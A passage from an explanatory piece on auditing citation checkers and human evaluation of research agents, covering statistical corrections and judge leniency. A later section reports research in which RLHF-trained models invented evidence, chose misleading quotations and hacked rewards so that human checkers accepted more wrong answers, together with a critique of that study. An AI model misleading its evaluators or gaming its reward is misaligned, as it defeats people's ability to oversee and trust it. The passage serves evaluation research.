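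Suppose a checker accepts 92% of 10,000 statements, and people read 200 of them. The checker accepts 180 of those 200. People reject 20 of the 180 but accept four that the checker rejected, so they accept 164. Their acceptance rate in the sample is 8 points lower than the checker's (16 ÷ 200), so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 statements is 84%.

The human labels alone would have given 82%. The sample happened to contain slightly more statements that the checker rejected than the full set does, and the method adjusts for that. The approximate variance of the estimate is

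variance of checker's labels ÷ 10,000 + variance of differences ÷ 200

This gives a 95% margin of 4.7 points either way, compared with 5.3 for the human labels alone. The improvement is small because the checker and the people disagreed on 24 statements. With only eight disagreements, the margin would fall to 2.8 points.

A poor checker does not make the estimate more precise. For example, if people judge 70% of statements to be supported and the checker disagrees with them on 30%, the corrected estimate is at best as precise as one from the human labels alone. The correction still removes the checker's bias if the human labels are right. If the auditor sampled some groups more heavily, the differences between the human and checker labels need the same weights as before.

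Each model needs its own human sample, because training can change how often the checker is wrong. Roit and colleagues found that their entailment model greatly overestimated the trained summarizer's reliability. The checker can also be wrong less often after training. In the study by Pham and colleagues, Gemma agreed with people on 90.8% of sentences from models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit, compared with 85.5% of sentences from the untrained models. Applying one model's correction to another could create a false improvement or hide a real one.

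### How well people and checkers agree

Recent audits of research agents have found that automatic judges are usually more lenient than people. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic judge with experts on reports about computer science. On the same claims, the two agreed 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision. *InsightRAG* (2026), which tests systems that write literature surveys, reports agreement on 20 of 24 pairs of claims and citations. The judge was more lenient in all four disagreements, although four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

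The false-positive rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured suggest that rubric judges are also lenient. Against the majority verdict of their panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 19.8% of scientific criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, while Qwen3-30B wrongly accepted 31.0% and wrongly rejected 1.5%. Constant leniency would mostly cancel out when an auditor compares two models, but training against a lenient judge can make its wrong acceptances more common.

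People also disagree, particularly about whole reports. The experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues chose the same result in only 55% of comparisons, and each took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports. Much of the disagreement was about ties, and agreement rose to 82.9% when the team gave half credit for comparisons in which only one expert declared a tie. Whole-report preferences were better at ranking systems on average than at identifying the better of two particular reports, so an audit should use them to compare models and use separate labels to measure citation quality.

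Narrower questions produce more consistent answers. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Zhang et al. (2026) asked graduate students to classify citation errors in 50 sentences. The students agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). An automatic method for finding where each error arose matched the students' answers on 75% of the relevant sentences.

Checking everything by hand is slow. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators examined every action and claim in 20 research sessions, about 8,800 items. One pass took 25 to 50 hours, even at 10 to 20 seconds per item. Agreement between the annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.83.

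### When wrong answers persuade people

Human readers are a weaker safeguard if training has made the model's mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

The researchers trained the models with PPO on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training. Each person had three minutes to check an answer against a story of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to test a program.

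| Task and training reward | Change in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On the story questions, models invented evidence or chose misleading quotations both before and after training, but afterwards their arguments were more consistent and people found them harder to reject. People spent the full three minutes both before and after, so less effort doesn't explain the change.

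In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this result to faults in the training setup. The reward model for the story task never received the story, so it couldn't assess whether an argument was true. The policy received so little of each story that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from the text it had.

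Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little but didn't game the reward, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the hacking. They tested only one setting and didn't repeat the human study.

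The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. Its human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors after a model trains against a grader without access to the source. A reward that only counts citations has the same weakness, whereas a support checker at least uses the cited passage. An audit is also easier for readers who are given the relevant 100-word passage than for readers who have three minutes to search a whole story.

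Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields against the wider literature, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so rejecting them all would have been about 80% accurate.

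The specialists then reviewed the claims again over four rounds. Whenever an AI agent's verdict differed from the current label, the agent had to present evidence, and a specialist decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Judging two competing explanations is probably easier than searching the literature unaided. But this approach makes people depend on the agent's evidence, so the agent shouldn't share a model family with the policy or its training checker.

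Planted errors can also show whether readers check both models' answers equally well. Suppose readers catch 80% of the errors planted in the baseline's answers but only 60% of those planted in the trained model's. If they reject 8% of the baseline's statements and 6% of the trained model's, and rarely reject good statements, the true failure rate is about 10% for both, even though the trained model appears to do better.

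This correction works only if planted errors are about as hard to find as the model's own, and they may be easier. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the mistakes of the models Wen and colleagues trained.
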